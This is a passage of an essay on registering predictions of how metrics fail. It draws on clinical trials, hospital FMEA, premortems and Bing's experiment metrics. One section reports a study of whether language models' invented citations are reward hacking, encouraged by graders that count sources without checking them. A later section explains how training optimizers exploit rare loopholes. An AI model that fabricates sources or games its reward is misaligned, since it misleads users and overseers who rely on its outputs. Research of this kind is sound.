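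Other explanations are harder to dismiss. Ordinary heart care had improved, which left new treatments less room to help. The institute had also become directly involved in running nearly 80% of the trials, whereas outside investigators had initiated most of the earlier ones. Trial size may also matter. *Agreement Between Mega-Trials and Smaller Trials*, a review of 120 very large trials, found that only 33 significantly favored the treatment on the primary outcome, and that very large trials tended to give less favorable results than the smaller ones before them. Since every trial after 2000 was registered and none before it was, the comparison cannot separate the effect of registration from that of anything else that changed around that year, and Kaplan and Irvin do not claim that registration caused the drop.

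### Positive results in psychology

Psychologists have compared registered and unregistered work from the same years, which avoids some of these problems. In *An Excess of Positive Results*, Scheel and colleagues (2021) examined the first hypothesis in each of 71 registered reports and 152 ordinary papers. The results supported that hypothesis in 44% of the registered reports and 96% of the ordinary papers.

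A rate of 96% is suspicious even without a comparison. If a share $\pi$ of the hypotheses that researchers test are true, the expected share of positive results is

$$\pi \times \text{power} + (1-\pi)\times 0.05$$

where power is the chance that a study detects an effect that exists, and 0.05 is the chance of a false positive. With 50% power, only half of the results would be positive even if every hypothesis were true. As Scheel, in *Positive result rates in psychology*, points out, power in psychology is notoriously low, so a very high rate of positive results probably means that negative ones go unreported. If half of all hypotheses were true and studies had 80% power, the expected rate would be 42.5%, close to that of the registered reports.

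But the two groups of papers may have differed in other ways. Many early registered reports repeated older experiments. *Registered Reports*, for example, introduced a special issue of 15 replications. Researchers may prefer to replicate findings they doubt, and they may also choose the format when they expect a negative result that would otherwise be hard to publish.

Pre-registration without a journal's promise to publish seems to make less difference. In *Preregistration in practice*, van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues (2023) matched 193 pre-registered psychology studies with 193 unregistered ones on similar topics from the same years, leaving out registered reports. They had predicted a lower share of positive results in the pre-registered studies but did not find one. Two earlier comparisons they describe did find a lower share (64% against 79%, and 48% against 66%), but both counted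 registered reports as pre-registered studies.

One possible reason is that the time stamp does little if journals still prefer positive results. Another is that the pre-registered studies had larger samples, which detect more real effects and could hide a drop in false positives. The evidence does not show which explanation is correct, but it suggests that the much lower share of positive results in registered reports depends partly on the journal's promise to publish, or on the kind of study that researchers submit in that format.

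### Changing the plan without saying so

A registered plan is useful only if the researchers follow it or disclose their changes. In *COMPare*, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) checked whether researchers had done so in every trial that five leading medical journals published during six weeks in late 2015. For each of the 67 trials, they listed the outcomes in the protocol or registry entry and searched the paper for them. A second researcher checked the list, and a senior colleague repeated the work. The checkers counted an outcome as correctly reported if the trial's researchers had declared the change in the paper.

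The 67 trials had correctly reported 76% of their planned primary outcomes and 55% of their secondary ones. They had also added 365 outcomes without declaring them, more than five per trial. Fifty-eight of the trials needed a correction. Goldacre and colleagues sent a letter about each to the journal that had published it, and the journals published 23 of the letters. The *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* rejected every letter, although both endorsed the reporting standard that the trials had breached.

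Researchers call this practice outcome switching, and it does not always make the treatment look better. Goldacre and colleagues cite a review in which switching favored statistically significant outcomes in about half of the trials that earlier studies had assessed. But a reader of only the published paper cannot tell whether a change was harmless or self-serving. A product team could similarly announce that a new feature increased use and leave out the limit it had set on complaints.

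Psychologists deviate from their plans too. Claesen, Gomes and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing dream to reality*, examined papers that had earned a pre-registration badge from the journal *Psychological Science* between 2015 and 2017. They excluded 11 of 38 plans because the final version was unclear or basic details were missing. Of the 27 remaining studies, two followed their plans and one disclosed every change. The other 24 had at least one undisclosed deviation, most often in the statistical analysis or the rules for excluding participants. Some of these deviations were small, and the checkers gave researchers the benefit of the doubt when a plan was vague.

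*Selective Hypothesis Reporting in Psychology* compared 459 pre-registrations with the resulting articles. More than half of the studies left out a registered hypothesis, more than half added a new one, and 18% changed the direction of a hypothesis. In a list of predicted metric failures, those changes would amount to deleting predicted failures that never happened, adding failures after they were observed, and reversing predictions that turned out wrong.

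Even specialists in research methods can misreport what they registered. In November 2023, John Protzko and colleagues published *High replicability of newly discovered social-behavioural findings is achievable* in *Nature Human Behaviour*. Four laboratories had looked for new effects and then tried to replicate 16 of them, using large samples and pre-registered plans. They reported that 86% of the replications succeeded and credited rigorous practices such as pre-registration. The paper also stated that its analyses were pre-registered.

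The individual experiments had registered plans, but the combined analysis behind the title did not. Joseph Bak-Coleman and Berna Devezer, who study scientific methods, raised the problem after comparing the paper with the project's records. They also argued that the project had originally set out to study a different question, why effects seem to shrink when researchers repeat an experiment. The journal retracted the paper in September 2024, citing among other concerns that the authors had selected outcome measures and analyses with knowledge of the data. The authors accepted that their statement about pre-registration was wrong but disputed the journal's other concerns.

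The records that exposed the error existed before the paper came out, but the paper still passed peer review. A time stamp therefore protects a prediction only if somebody compares the original file with the final report. A company that keeps a failure list should assign that comparison to someone who did not design the metric.

### A fixed prediction can still be wrong

Registration makes a prediction harder to rewrite, but it does not make people better at predicting. The teams behind the later heart trials were experts with years of earlier evidence, yet only 2 of their 25 treatments showed a benefit on the primary outcome. This does not prove that they forecast badly, because doctors run trials when they are unsure whether a treatment works, and a registered hypothesis normally has no probability attached. An investigator who privately gave a drug a 10% chance of working would file the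 same hypothesis as one who gave it 90%.

Registration might improve predictions indirectly, by making people plan more carefully or by showing them how often they have been wrong. Van den Akker and colleagues found that pre-registered studies more often included a power analysis, a calculation of how many participants a study needs. This is evidence of better planning, but it doesn't show that registration improves forecasts. Registering a failure list therefore guards against hindsight and the quiet deletion of entries, but it can't be relied on to make the entries better.

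### A registration form for machine learning

Machine learning researchers train a model on one set of data, tune it on another, and test it on a separate third set. This helps keep them from fooling themselves, but they can still choose the question and the metric after seeing which choices look good. *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from social media. A model was right almost 100% of the time when predicting whether a post would get at least ten re-posts, but explained only about 35% of the variation when predicting the number of re-posts. Few posts reach ten re-posts, so a model can be right nearly every time by always answering no.

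Hofman and colleagues proposed registering in two steps. Before training, researchers state their question, the outcome they want to predict, the data, the metric and the simpler methods they will compare their model against. Before opening the test set, they record the final model and its settings, along with any changes to what they first registered. They can experiment freely between the two steps, and readers can see what changed.

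The researchers tried the form with six PhD students, who each had 90 minutes to build a model that predicted depression in teenagers. Several students needed reminders to commit to one plan instead of listing options. One later preferred a different way of filling in missing data but kept to the registered one. When asked what they would do if the test result were disappointing, half described steps that would reuse the test set, which could make the final score misleading. Five of the six saw benefits in the form. The trial shows that people can use the form, but with so few participants and no comparison group, it can't show whether the form improves results.

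The form also doesn't prompt researchers to write down how the metric they register could mislead. Hofman and colleagues acknowledge that somebody could register a model that optimizes a poor proxy for real-world success. Registration would stop the researcher from switching to a more flattering metric, but it wouldn't make the original one a better proxy.

### A registered study of fake citations

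In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) registered predictions about a kind of reward hacking. Language models often invent references, and Naboulsi asked whether training encourages them to. It might if graders prefer answers with sources but do not check them, because a fake source would then get the same reward as a real one.

Naboulsi compared base models, which have only learned to predict text, with post-trained versions, which developers have trained further to follow instructions and give answers people prefer. Twelve models answered 900 questions about US case law, science and medicine. A third of the questions concerned well-known works, a third concerned obscure ones, and the rest had no correct source. Each model answered every question under four prompts, for a total of 43,200 answers. Naboulsi filed the hypotheses and the analysis plan in May 2026,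 before any of these answers existed.

| Registered hypothesis | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| H1.1: Post-training raises fabrication most for obscure but real works | Compare the rise across the three kinds of question | Did not hold. Fabrication rose for all three, with no significant extra rise for obscure works |
| H1.2: Asking for citations raises fabrication more in post-trained models than in base models | Compare a plain question with a request for at least two citations | Held. The rate rose from 34% to 74% in post-trained models and fell from 9% to 1% in base models |
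| H1.2b: The prediction about asking for citations, applied to closed commercial models | Repeat the comparison on those models | Untested, because Naboulsi collected no data from them |
| H1.3: A simple classifier can detect fabrication from a large model's internal activity | Score of at least 0.70, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect | Untested on the registered model, which has 70 billion parameters. On one with 8 billion, a classifier trained on general true and false statements scored 0.43, and one trained on citations scored 0.89 |
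| H1.4: A grader that sees only surface features of citations prefers post-trained answers | Preference in at least 60% of pairs | Held, at 86%. It fell to 52% when both answers had the same number of citations |

The failed hypothesis is the most informative for forecasting. On questions about obscure works, the estimated fabrication rate rose from about 5% in base models to 57% after the last stage of training. Naboulsi correctly expected a large rise but misjudged where it would concentrate. A list of predicted failures can also name the right class of failure but the wrong instance.

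H1.4 held for a narrower reason than the hypothesis suggests. The grader could see the number of citations, their format, and how plausible the authors and journals looked, but it rewarded the number almost exclusively. A developer who relied on the headline figure of 86% might have missed this and tried to make graders better at spotting odd-looking references.

Naboulsi recorded 14 amendments after registration. The plan called for 23 models, but Naboulsi ran only 12 and noticed the shortfall after H1.1 had failed. With 12 models, the chance of detecting an effect of the expected size was 73% instead of the planned 97.5%. Naboulsi then added three models from the original list, under a rule fixed before they produced any answers. That raised the chance to 83%, and H1.1 failed again. H1.2 held with the extra models, although one of them, a base model, fabricated more when asked for citations,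 unlike the other three base models.

Another amendment concerned a rival explanation for H1.2. A request for citations might simply produce longer answers, with more room for fake references. The plan therefore included a prompt asking for a long answer without mentioning sources. In a pilot on a different model, this prompt had produced more fabrication than the request for citations, and the plan had no rule for that outcome. Naboulsi's first draft of a new rule would have treated every possible result as compatible with the theory. Two rounds of review caught this, and the final rule specified which result would count against the theory. In the main study, the request for citations produced more fabrication than the request for length, by 13 percentage points before correction for errors in the citation checks and 28 points after.

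A language model with web search checked most of the citations behind these rates. Naboulsi, who did all the manual checking, judged that about a fifth of the citations the model called fake were real. The comparisons between prompts are more reliable than the exact percentages.

Naboulsi concludes that fake citations may be reward hacking, but that the study does not prove it. Models trained to follow instructions may invent citations when asked for ones they do not have, even if they were never rewarded for faking them. Telling the two explanations apart would require changing the reward during training. When Naboulsi registered the study, invented references were already a familiar problem and all the models existed. The study is therefore a good test of predictions about trained models, but not an example of predicting a metric's failure before optimization began.

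### Whether exploratory work can be registered

Engineers often object that they cannot register work whose direction depends on what they find. Søgaard and colleagues present this objection in a dialogue between two invented philosophers. The skeptic, Socart, cites a study of multilingual BERT, a language model that can apply what it learns in one language to others. The researchers found that this transfer worked even between languages with different scripts, and best between languages with similar structures. Socart doubts that they could have predicted these results, or even which comparisons would be interesting.

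Zeny, who defends registration, replies that the researchers could have listed the comparisons in advance, or labeled the work as exploratory and registered nothing. Exploration produces hypotheses, which a later registered study can test on new data. Socart answers that the label may not stay neutral, because if registered work looks more trustworthy, supervisors will steer students toward safe predictions. Researchers can also explore first, then register what they have already found. Zeny suggests registering before data collection, but many teams in language research reuse the same datasets, so the data have often already been collected.

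As a compromise, Søgaard and colleagues propose requiring registration only for work that tests a hypothesis and where a mistake could do serious harm, as in legal or medical applications. They argue that elsewhere experiments are cheap and other researchers soon correct the errors. They allow that very large language models may be an exception because they are expensive to train.

The objection is persuasive against registering a complete engineering plan. Designers of driving rewards, for instance, mostly worked by trial and error, and a rule that froze their first reward would have kept its flaws. But a team that registers only a list of expected failures can still change the reward as often as it likes during small experiments. It can then write down how it expects the chosen version to fail before starting the expensive run. If it changes the reward again during that run, it can add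 a new, dated list and keep the old one.

Clinical trials have an obvious deadline for registration, which is before the first patient receives treatment. Søgaard and colleagues see no equivalent in most language research. A large training run does have a clear deadline, which is the decision to start it. The team can include problems it found in small experiments in its list of predictions, as long as it discloses where they came from. If a pilot has already exposed a loophole, the team should get no credit for foresight when the loophole reappears in the main run.

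## Failure lists in hospitals and the premortem exercise

Most registered hypotheses predict success. Hospitals also record predictions of failure, in lists of the ways a procedure could go wrong. They often make these lists with failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), which they have used since the early 1990s and which is also common in aerospace and car making. Researchers have compared some of the lists with the incidents that staff reported. A medical procedure is not a metric, but a failure list for a metric would need the same kind of check.

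### From a process map to a priority number

A hospital picks a risky process and assembles a team from the professions involved. The team draws a flowchart of the process, then asks at each step what could go wrong, why, and with what effect. It scores each failure, usually from 1 to 10, on how severe the harm would be, how likely the failure is, and how hard it would be to detect. The team multiplies the three scores to get the risk priority number, ranks the failures by it, and recommends ways to reduce the risks.

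*Evaluation of failure modes and effect analysis for routine risk assessment* (2021) contains such a list from a UK center that treats lung cancer with radiation. In one row, staff do not take the images that would confirm the patient's position, so the beam may be off target. The team scored this failure 4 each for severity, likelihood and detectability, for a priority number of 4 × 4 × 4 = 64. In another row, no clinician is available to outline the treatment area. That failure scored 3 for severity, 4 for likelihood and only 1 for detectability, because planners who review the workload would notice the delay. Its priority number is 12, so the missing images take priority.

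The multiplication has no sound basis, even though the ranking seems sensible here. Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012) explain in *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* that these are ordinal scales, which put things in order without fixing the distance between them. An 8 for severity is worse than a 4, but not necessarily twice as bad. In their study, a likelihood of 8 meant about once a month and 9 meant once every three or four days. Going from 8 to 9 makes a failure about nine times as frequent, but raises the priority number by only an eighth.

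Very different failures can also get the same number. A frequent nuisance with scores of 3, 8 and 8 gets 192, and so does a rare but serious injury with scores of 8, 3 and 8. If the team raises both severity scores by one point, the nuisance rises to 256 but the injury only to 216, so a small disagreement about a minor harm can reorder the list.

The radiotherapy worksheet has a second ranking number that appears to avoid multiplication. Its values fit a simple rule: subtract one from each score and write the three digits side by side, with severity first. The missing images become 333 and the absent clinician 230. This preserves the order of each scale, but it ranks a nearly impossible failure above a common one that is a single point less severe. A team with a metric can avoid both problems by estimating real quantities, which can legitimately be multiplied. For example, a 20% chance of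 losing 50 hours of work is an expected loss of 10 hours.

### What the hospital teams missed

In 2009 Shebl and colleagues recruited two teams at two teaching hospitals in the same English hospital trust. The teams separately analyzed how staff prescribe, give and monitor the antibiotics vancomycin and gentamicin. A researcher then followed pharmacists on the wards for two weeks, spent two days in the laboratories, and recorded the same main steps that both teams had mapped.

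The teams found it harder to think of everything that could go wrong. Shebl and colleagues invited 70 staff to take part, and 14 did. They later showed the results to the other 56, but only three replied, all senior doctors. One pointed out that the teams had missed important failures, such as failures in checking for allergies and recording the patient's weight and age.

When two teams analyze the same process, the overlap between their lists gives a rough idea of how many failures both have missed. Suppose each team lists 40 failures and 10 appear on both lists. The second team found a quarter of the first team's failures, so its 40 may be a quarter of all the failures, which would make the total 160. The teams would have listed 70 different failures between them and missed 90. This calculation assumes that every failure is equally easy to think of. In practice, both teams tend to think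 of the obvious ones, which increases the overlap and makes the estimate too low. *Application of failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) to improve medication safety* (Anjalee, Rutter and Samaranayake, 2021) also used two independent teams of pharmacists to study how a Sri Lankan hospital dispenses medicines.

To compare the teams' lists with real events, Shebl and colleagues searched the trust's incident database for January 2006 to January 2009. They found 52 incidents involving the two antibiotics and excluded 30, for example because the patient was a child or on dialysis. The teams had listed the type of failure behind 13 of the remaining 22 incidents, or 59%. They had missed omitted doses, which accounted for seven incidents and were the most common type of failure in the database, and prescriptions for the wrong route, which accounted for two.

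These incidents had happened before the teams met, so this was not strictly a test of forecasting. The teams worked from experience, yet they did not list omitted doses, which colleagues had already reported. A team with a new metric has no such experience and could well do worse. If the new metric replaces an older one, the team can first read the complaints about the old one, much as Shebl and colleagues suggest that hospital teams consult audits and incident reports.

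Later evidence is similar. At the UK radiotherapy center, the local analysis had anticipated 25 of 38 incidents (66%).

### How incomplete reporting limits the test

Staff report only a small part of what goes wrong. Shebl and colleagues cite a study in which a hospital's reporting systems picked up about 6% of the adverse events that reviewers found in patient records. In another, voluntary reports identified 1% of prescribing errors. Nurses estimate that 25% to 63% of medication errors are reported.

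The 59% is therefore a share of reported incidents, not of all incidents. If nurses report an omitted dose more readily than a wrong one, the teams may have foreseen more than 59% of the actual failures. Reporting could also be biased the other way, which would make the figure too high. With only 22 incidents, the uncertainty from chance alone spans roughly 39% to 77%. Precision, the share of listed failures that occurred, is even harder to measure, because a listed failure may have happened without anyone reporting it.

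Poor reporting also makes it hard to judge the teams' scores. The teams expected most failures to recur at least once a month, while staff who had reported similar incidents mostly expected them about once a year. But if staff report 6% of cases, a failure that happens monthly is reported only about once every 17 months, so the teams may have been right. The teams also gave most failures a severity of 5 to 7, whereas the reported incidents had caused minor harm or none. Shebl and colleagues suggest that the teams may have imagined the worst outcome, while the people reporting had seen what happened to the patient.

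A team that optimizes a metric often has better records than a hospital because software can log every attempt. But someone still has to recognize the failures in the logs. Checking a random sample of attempts by hand would avoid relying on what people choose to report.

### Reviewing and updating a list

Colleagues who are shown a finished list may not notice what it lacks. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Managing Overconfidence* describes an experiment with a fault tree, a diagram of the possible causes of a problem. Researchers removed six of the twelve causes on one branch and asked managers in the hospitality industry how likely each remaining cause was. Managers who were aware of the missing causes should have moved the probability of those causes to the category "all other", but they moved very little of it. A reviewer will probably be more useful if they write a separate list before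 seeing the team's.

Lack of time also limits these analyses. *Testing Failure Mode and Effect Analysis* followed the method for six months in hospital care for children and adolescents. Staff proposed 19 analyses and completed 8, and lack of time was the reason for 7 of the other 11. *A group‐based hands‐on seminar for teaching failure mode and effects analysis* covers a course on a type of precision radiotherapy, where groups with little time for discussion mostly listed failures already common in routine practice. Familiar failures are worth listing, but a new metric may also fail in ways that nobody on the team has seen.

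Some hospitals use incidents to improve their failure lists. *Improving the safety of radiotherapy treatment processes via incident‐driven FMEA feedback loops* (2024) describes a pilot in which a safety officer checked whether each report of a new problem matched a failure already in the database. The officer considered unmatched problems for the risk assessment if they could expose someone to unintended radiation. A team can update its list of a metric's possible failures in the same way, as long as it also keeps the original, dated list.

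### The premortem

FMEA works through a process step by step, which is difficult if the process does not exist yet, whereas a premortem needs only a plan. In the version the psychologist Gary Klein described in 2007, a leader briefs the team on the plan and then tells them it has failed spectacularly. Each person privately writes down every reason they can think of for the failure. They take turns reading out one reason at a time, starting with the project manager, who later uses the full list to strengthen the plan.

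Writing alone lets people raise doubts they might otherwise suppress out of politeness or office politics. In *The premortem*, Collins retells Klein's example of a military software project in which a previously silent team member revealed that the algorithms would not run efficiently on the laptops used in the field. The developers had a shortcut that solved the problem but had been reluctant to mention it.

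The best-known evidence for the premortem is a 1989 experiment by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington. Klein writes in *Performing a Project Premortem* that people in the experiment became 30% better able to "correctly identify reasons for future outcomes" when they imagined that the event had already happened. According to Collins, however, people produced about 30% more reasons when they imagined that the event had certainly happened than when they considered that it might, and the researchers did not assess how good the reasons were. On this account, the extra reasons could all be wrong, so the experiment does not support the word "correctly".

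Elizabeth Veinott, Klein and Sterling Wiggins tested the premortem itself in 2010. Their abstract is in the *Proceedings Book of Abstracts* of ISCRAM, a conference on information systems for crisis management. They asked 178 people to evaluate a university's plan for an H1N1 flu epidemic and rate their confidence in it. Participants critiqued the plan, listed pros and cons, listed only cons, did a premortem, or served as a baseline group. According to Collins, the premortem lowered confidence the most, by about twice as much as either kind of list. Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott (2020), in *Premortem*, found a similar drop among 53 students who evaluated a plan for responding to a security breach. In a second experiment, with 43 students, confidence did not differ significantly between those who did the premortem alone and those who did it in a group.

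Lower confidence is an improvement only if people were too confident to begin with. Nobody carried out the flu plan, so the experiment cannot show whose confidence was most accurate or whether the reasons people gave were good predictions.

*How to Catch a Black Swan*, a 2016 study that Collins summarizes, compared premortems with ordinary brainstorming. In teams of four to six, 101 experienced program managers and engineers worked on a plan to add a new kind of fuse to a torpedo. The scenario came from a real project that had run into serious problems its planners had missed. A panel of experts, who did not know which method each team had used, checked whether the teams' lists included those problems. Premortem teams identified more of them, and more risks that the panel judged both creative and plausible. This is the most relevant result for failure lists, though it comes from a single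 historical case.

Records from working projects are weaker evidence. EFCOG's *Use of Premortem Technique in Risk Identification* (2017), from a group of contractors to the US Department of Energy, reviewed 39 premortems at the Savannah River nuclear site. They took about three hours each and identified 1,232 risks, an average of 32 per premortem. Of the 425 risks that reached the projects' official registers, 313 (74%) came from premortems and the rest from later reviews. But the premortems came first, so they got credit for any risk that both methods would have found. The figure also counts every risk the teams thought worth tracking, whether or not it occurred.

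A longer list also doesn't guarantee a better plan. In *Premortems in Game Development Teams*, Roose, Lehman and Veinott (2023) followed ten teams during a year-long project. On average, a team named 17.8 reasons its game might fail and 16.7 remedies. Many of the reasons involved excessive complexity, yet few teams simplified their designs.

Premortems may also lead people to blame the wrong things. *Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, 2021) reports a pilot and three pre-registered studies that Gandhi ran with Annie Duke and Maurice Schweitzer. The 2,345 participants predicted sports results, set health goals or solved anagrams. Premortems lowered their confidence, especially compared with imagining success, but participants blamed more of their imagined failures on causes outside their control, such as luck or the weather. They were no more likely to act to improve their results. A team doing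 a premortem on a metric could similarly write "users will abuse it" when "we count clicks and ignore complaints" would be more useful.

### Why an optimizer is a harder case

Much of this applies to metrics, though the likelihood scores apply less well. People can write their lists separately before discussing them, imagine that the metric has risen while performance on the goal has worsened, and check old incidents for failures they forgot.

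If a hospital prevents six of ten common errors, it can expect fewer errors overall, because the other four do not usually become more frequent. A nurse who forgets a dose is not looking for errors that the FMEA team left off its list. An optimizer, such as a training process or a workforce competing on a leaderboard, tries different behaviors and repeats those that raise the metric, so if a team closes nine of ten loopholes, the optimizer may find the tenth and use it constantly.

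Even a very unlikely discovery becomes likely when the search is long enough. Suppose each attempt at a task has a 1 in 10,000 chance of stumbling on a loophole, and a training run makes 100,000 independent attempts. The chance that at least one attempt finds it is

$$1-(1-0.0001)^{100{,}000}\approx 0.99995$$

If exploiting the loophole earns more reward than doing the task as intended, training will tend to make the exploit more common. An FMEA team would have given this failure the lowest likelihood score and so ranked it lower. When the metric will be optimized, the team also needs to estimate how much reward the behavior earns and how many attempts the run will make.

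Hospitals also have this problem to some extent, because their staff respond to numbers. Shebl and colleagues warn that a team can become preoccupied with lowering its priority numbers instead of protecting patients. Rescoring detectability from 8 to 4 halves a failure's priority number, even if nothing on the ward has changed.

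## Bing's search metrics and tests against past experiments

Hospital teams could check their failure lists only against incomplete incident reports. Companies that run websites have better records because they test changes in randomized experiments. In an A/B test, a company shows the existing version of a product to one random group of users and a changed version to another, then compares how the groups behave. Large companies run thousands of these tests and keep the results, so they can check how changes they already understand would have scored on a proposed metric.

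### A bug that raised queries and revenue

Microsoft's search engine Bing had two main long-term business goals: a larger share of all searches and more revenue per search. During one experiment, a bug gave some users very poor search results. *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012) reports that distinct queries per user rose by more than 10% and revenue per user by more than 30%, so both metrics wrongly indicated a clear improvement.

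Revenue rose because the ads looked more useful next to bad results, so people clicked on them more. To explain the extra queries, Kohavi and colleagues split a month's total into three factors:

$$\text{queries} = \text{users} \times \frac{\text{sessions}}{\text{user}} \times \frac{\text{queries}}{\text{session}}$$

A session starts with a query and ends after 30 minutes without activity. In an A/B test the company sets the number of users in each group, so the change can affect only queries per session and sessions per user. Suppose a user has 10 sessions a month with 2 queries each, or 20 queries. If worse results force people to rephrase their searches, the average might rise to 2.5 queries per session. Even if annoyed users cut back to 9 sessions, the total rises to 22.5. It falls below 20 only when users have fewer than 8 sessions a month, and the test may end before then.

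Queries per session is also hard to interpret by itself. A rise may mean people need more attempts, while a fall may mean they find answers sooner or give up. The team therefore made sessions per user a key part of Bing's main metric for experiments, reasoning that satisfied users come back more often.

### Whether the team could have derived the failure

Anyone at Bing could have predicted this failure before the bug, because it follows from the metric's definition and the fact that people who don't find an answer often search again. Members of the team had come close in an earlier paper on pitfalls in online experiments. The first pitfall it lists is choosing a metric that is easy to improve by doing something clearly wrong for the business, which describes this kind of failure in general but not this specific one. Kohavi and colleagues do not date the bug or mention a recorded prediction,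 so the case doesn't show that anyone predicted the failure.

The new metric also depends on the team's assumption that a better experience would eventually attract more users. An A/B test cannot check this because it fixes the number of users. Sessions per user is also hard to measure precisely. Running a test for longer usually gives a more precise result, but at Bing the differences between users' session counts grew fast enough to cancel the benefit. To gain precision, the team had to include more users each day.

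Other failures cannot be predicted from a metric's definition. In another Bing experiment, engineers added code that ran whenever a user clicked on a search result. The code slowed the site slightly, yet recorded clicks went up. When a user left the page, browsers such as Safari often canceled the message reporting the click, and the delay gave more of these messages time to arrive. Predicting this would have required knowing how each browser handled the messages. Internet Explorer did not cancel them, so the team learned to suspect any rise in clicks that came only from other browsers.

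### How often product teams predict results correctly

Product teams are often wrong even about whether a change will improve a metric. Kohavi and colleagues report that only a third of the ideas Microsoft tested improved the metrics they were meant to improve. They also report that about 10% of the roughly 12,000 experiments Google ran in 2009 led to business changes, and that Netflix considered 90% of what it tried to be wrong. Spotify's *Beyond Winning* (2025) gives a success rate of about 12% for the two parts of the company that run around 80% of its experiments.

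These figures don't directly measure forecasting skill. A team may test an idea it thinks has only a 20% chance of working, and many of Spotify's tests check that a technical update does no harm. The Google figure counts business decisions, not correct predictions. The closest thing to a forecasting record is an informal estimate by Regis Hadiaris of Quicken Loans, who reported that after five years of running tests, he guessed their results correctly about 33% of the time. Still, if most ideas that look good to a product team fail, the team's intuitions about which metric reflects users' interests also need testing.

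### Scoring a metric on past experiments

*Measuring Metrics* (Dmitriev and Wu, 2016) describes how Bing began to test metrics against past experiments. Analysts collected more than 100 experiments, including some with known bugs, and labeled each one as good or bad for users. To choose the labels, a panel reviewed each experiment with the person who had run it, using user studies and feedback as well as metrics. The labels could not simply follow Bing's launch decisions, because the company launches some changes for technical reasons and replaces some good ideas with later versions. Labels based only on existing metrics would have biased the test toward those metrics.

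To test a new metric, an analyst calculates it for every experiment in the collection. $N^+$ is the number of experiments in which the metric changed significantly in the direction of the label, and $N^-$ is the number in which it changed significantly in the opposite direction. If there are $N$ experiments in all, the score is

$$\text{label agreement} = \frac{\max(N^+, N^-)}{N}$$

The formula takes the larger count because lower values are better for some metrics, such as loading time. The table gives an invented example with ten experiments. A dash means no significant change.

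| Experiment | Label | Queries per user | Sessions per user | Click rate on results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Good | Down | – | Up |
| 2 | Good | Down | – | Up |
| 3 | Good | – | Up | Up |
| 4 | Good | Down | – | – |
| 5 | Good | Up | – | Up |
| 6 | Good | – | – | Down |
| 7 | Bad | Up | – | Down |
| 8 | Bad | Up | Down | Down |
| 9 | Bad | Up | – | Down |
| 10 | Bad | – | – | – |

If the goal is to raise queries per user, the metric matches the label once and contradicts it six times. It scores 6/10 only if the goal is to reduce it. Sessions per user never contradicts the label, but it scores only 2/10 because it rarely changes. Click rate scores 7/10. Its one error is experiment 6, in which Bing shows the answer on the results page and users no longer need to click.

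Bing's real results were similar. Queries per user agreed with the labels better when a decrease counted as an improvement, and so did the click rate on ads. Of the common metrics that Dmitriev and Wu compared, sessions per user agreed with the labels least and click rates on search results agreed most. A small change in a metric's definition can also matter. One metric measured the time until a user's first click, and another the time until the first click after which the user stayed away from Bing for at least 30 seconds. The second agreed with three times as many labels and contradicted no more of them.

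Ten experiments are too few for choosing among many candidate metrics. A useless metric that moved at random in eight experiments would match at least seven of the labels about 3.5% of the time. If a team tried 20 such metrics, and they moved independently, at least one would match that many about 51% of the time. The team should therefore write down the direction it expects each metric to move before looking at the results, and set some experiments aside to test the winner. Dmitriev and Wu also warn that their labeled collection is biased because analysts chose experiments that seemed interesting. They encourage colleagues to repeat each test on a random sample of recent experiments.

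### Stand-ins for slow outcomes

Labeling experiments by hand is slow and expensive, so many companies instead compare a candidate metric with one they trust more but find harder to measure, such as subscriber retention. They call the trusted metric a north star and the faster substitute a proxy metric.

At Google, Tripuraneni, Richardson and colleagues (2023), in *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments*, studied 307 A/B tests of a recommendation system. They defined a proxy's quality as the correlation between its measured effect and the true effect on the long-term metric:

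$$\text{quality} = \frac{\rho}{\sqrt{1+\text{noise}/\text{signal}}}$$

Here $\rho$ is the correlation between the true effects on the two metrics. The signal is the variance of the proxy's true effect across experiments, and the noise is the variance of the random error in measuring that effect. Suppose proxy A has a $\rho$ of 0.8 and a noise-to-signal ratio of 8, while proxy B has a $\rho$ of 0.5 and a ratio of 0.44. A's quality is 0.27 and B's is 0.42, so B is the better proxy. With 100 times as many users, the noise falls to a hundredth of its previous value, and the qualities become 0.77 for A and 0.50 for B. The best proxy therefore depends on the size of the experiment.

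Google's experts had picked three metrics that they believed were relevant to long-term satisfaction. Tripuraneni and colleagues combined them, then scored the combination and each metric on experiments they had held back. The score was the number of decisions that agreed with the long-term metric minus the number that contradicted it, scaled so that the maximum was 1. The combination scored 0.67, while the individual metrics scored 0.61, 0.22 and 0.10. Because experts had picked even the lowest-scoring metric, a team that relied on expert judgment could have chosen it.

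Random error can make a bad proxy look good. If the group that sees a new design happens to include more of the enthusiastic users, its clicks and retention will both be higher even if the design has no effect. Chou, Gray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments*, avoided this problem by randomly splitting the users in each experiment. They used one part to choose the winning version and the other to measure its benefit. On 123 past tests at Netflix, they estimated that a rule based on a new proxy would have increased gains in the north star by about 33%. The p-values, between 0.07 and 0.09, were slightly above the usual 0.05 threshold for significance, but Netflix adopted the rule.

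But removing shared random error does not always help. *The Noise Is the Signal* (Provenzano, 2026) used 262 experiments at the online retailer Zalando to rank 69 candidate proxies. The north star was profit during the test and the following four weeks, and only about 10% of the variation in its measured effects reflected real differences between experiments. The shared error was informative because proxies closely related to profit among individual customers also tended to respond to changes as profit did. Subtracting the error narrowed the gaps between good and bad candidates without reducing the noise in the profit figures. In simulations based on the Zalando data, a ranking with no correction put 82% of pairs in the right order, compared with 64% for the worst method. A milder correction that left the shared error in place reached 85%.

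Provenzano also found that a few experiments dominated the comparison. For the median candidate, the 262 experiments provided only about as much evidence as ten. A company with hundreds of past tests may therefore have little more evidence for choosing a metric than the table of ten experiments contains.

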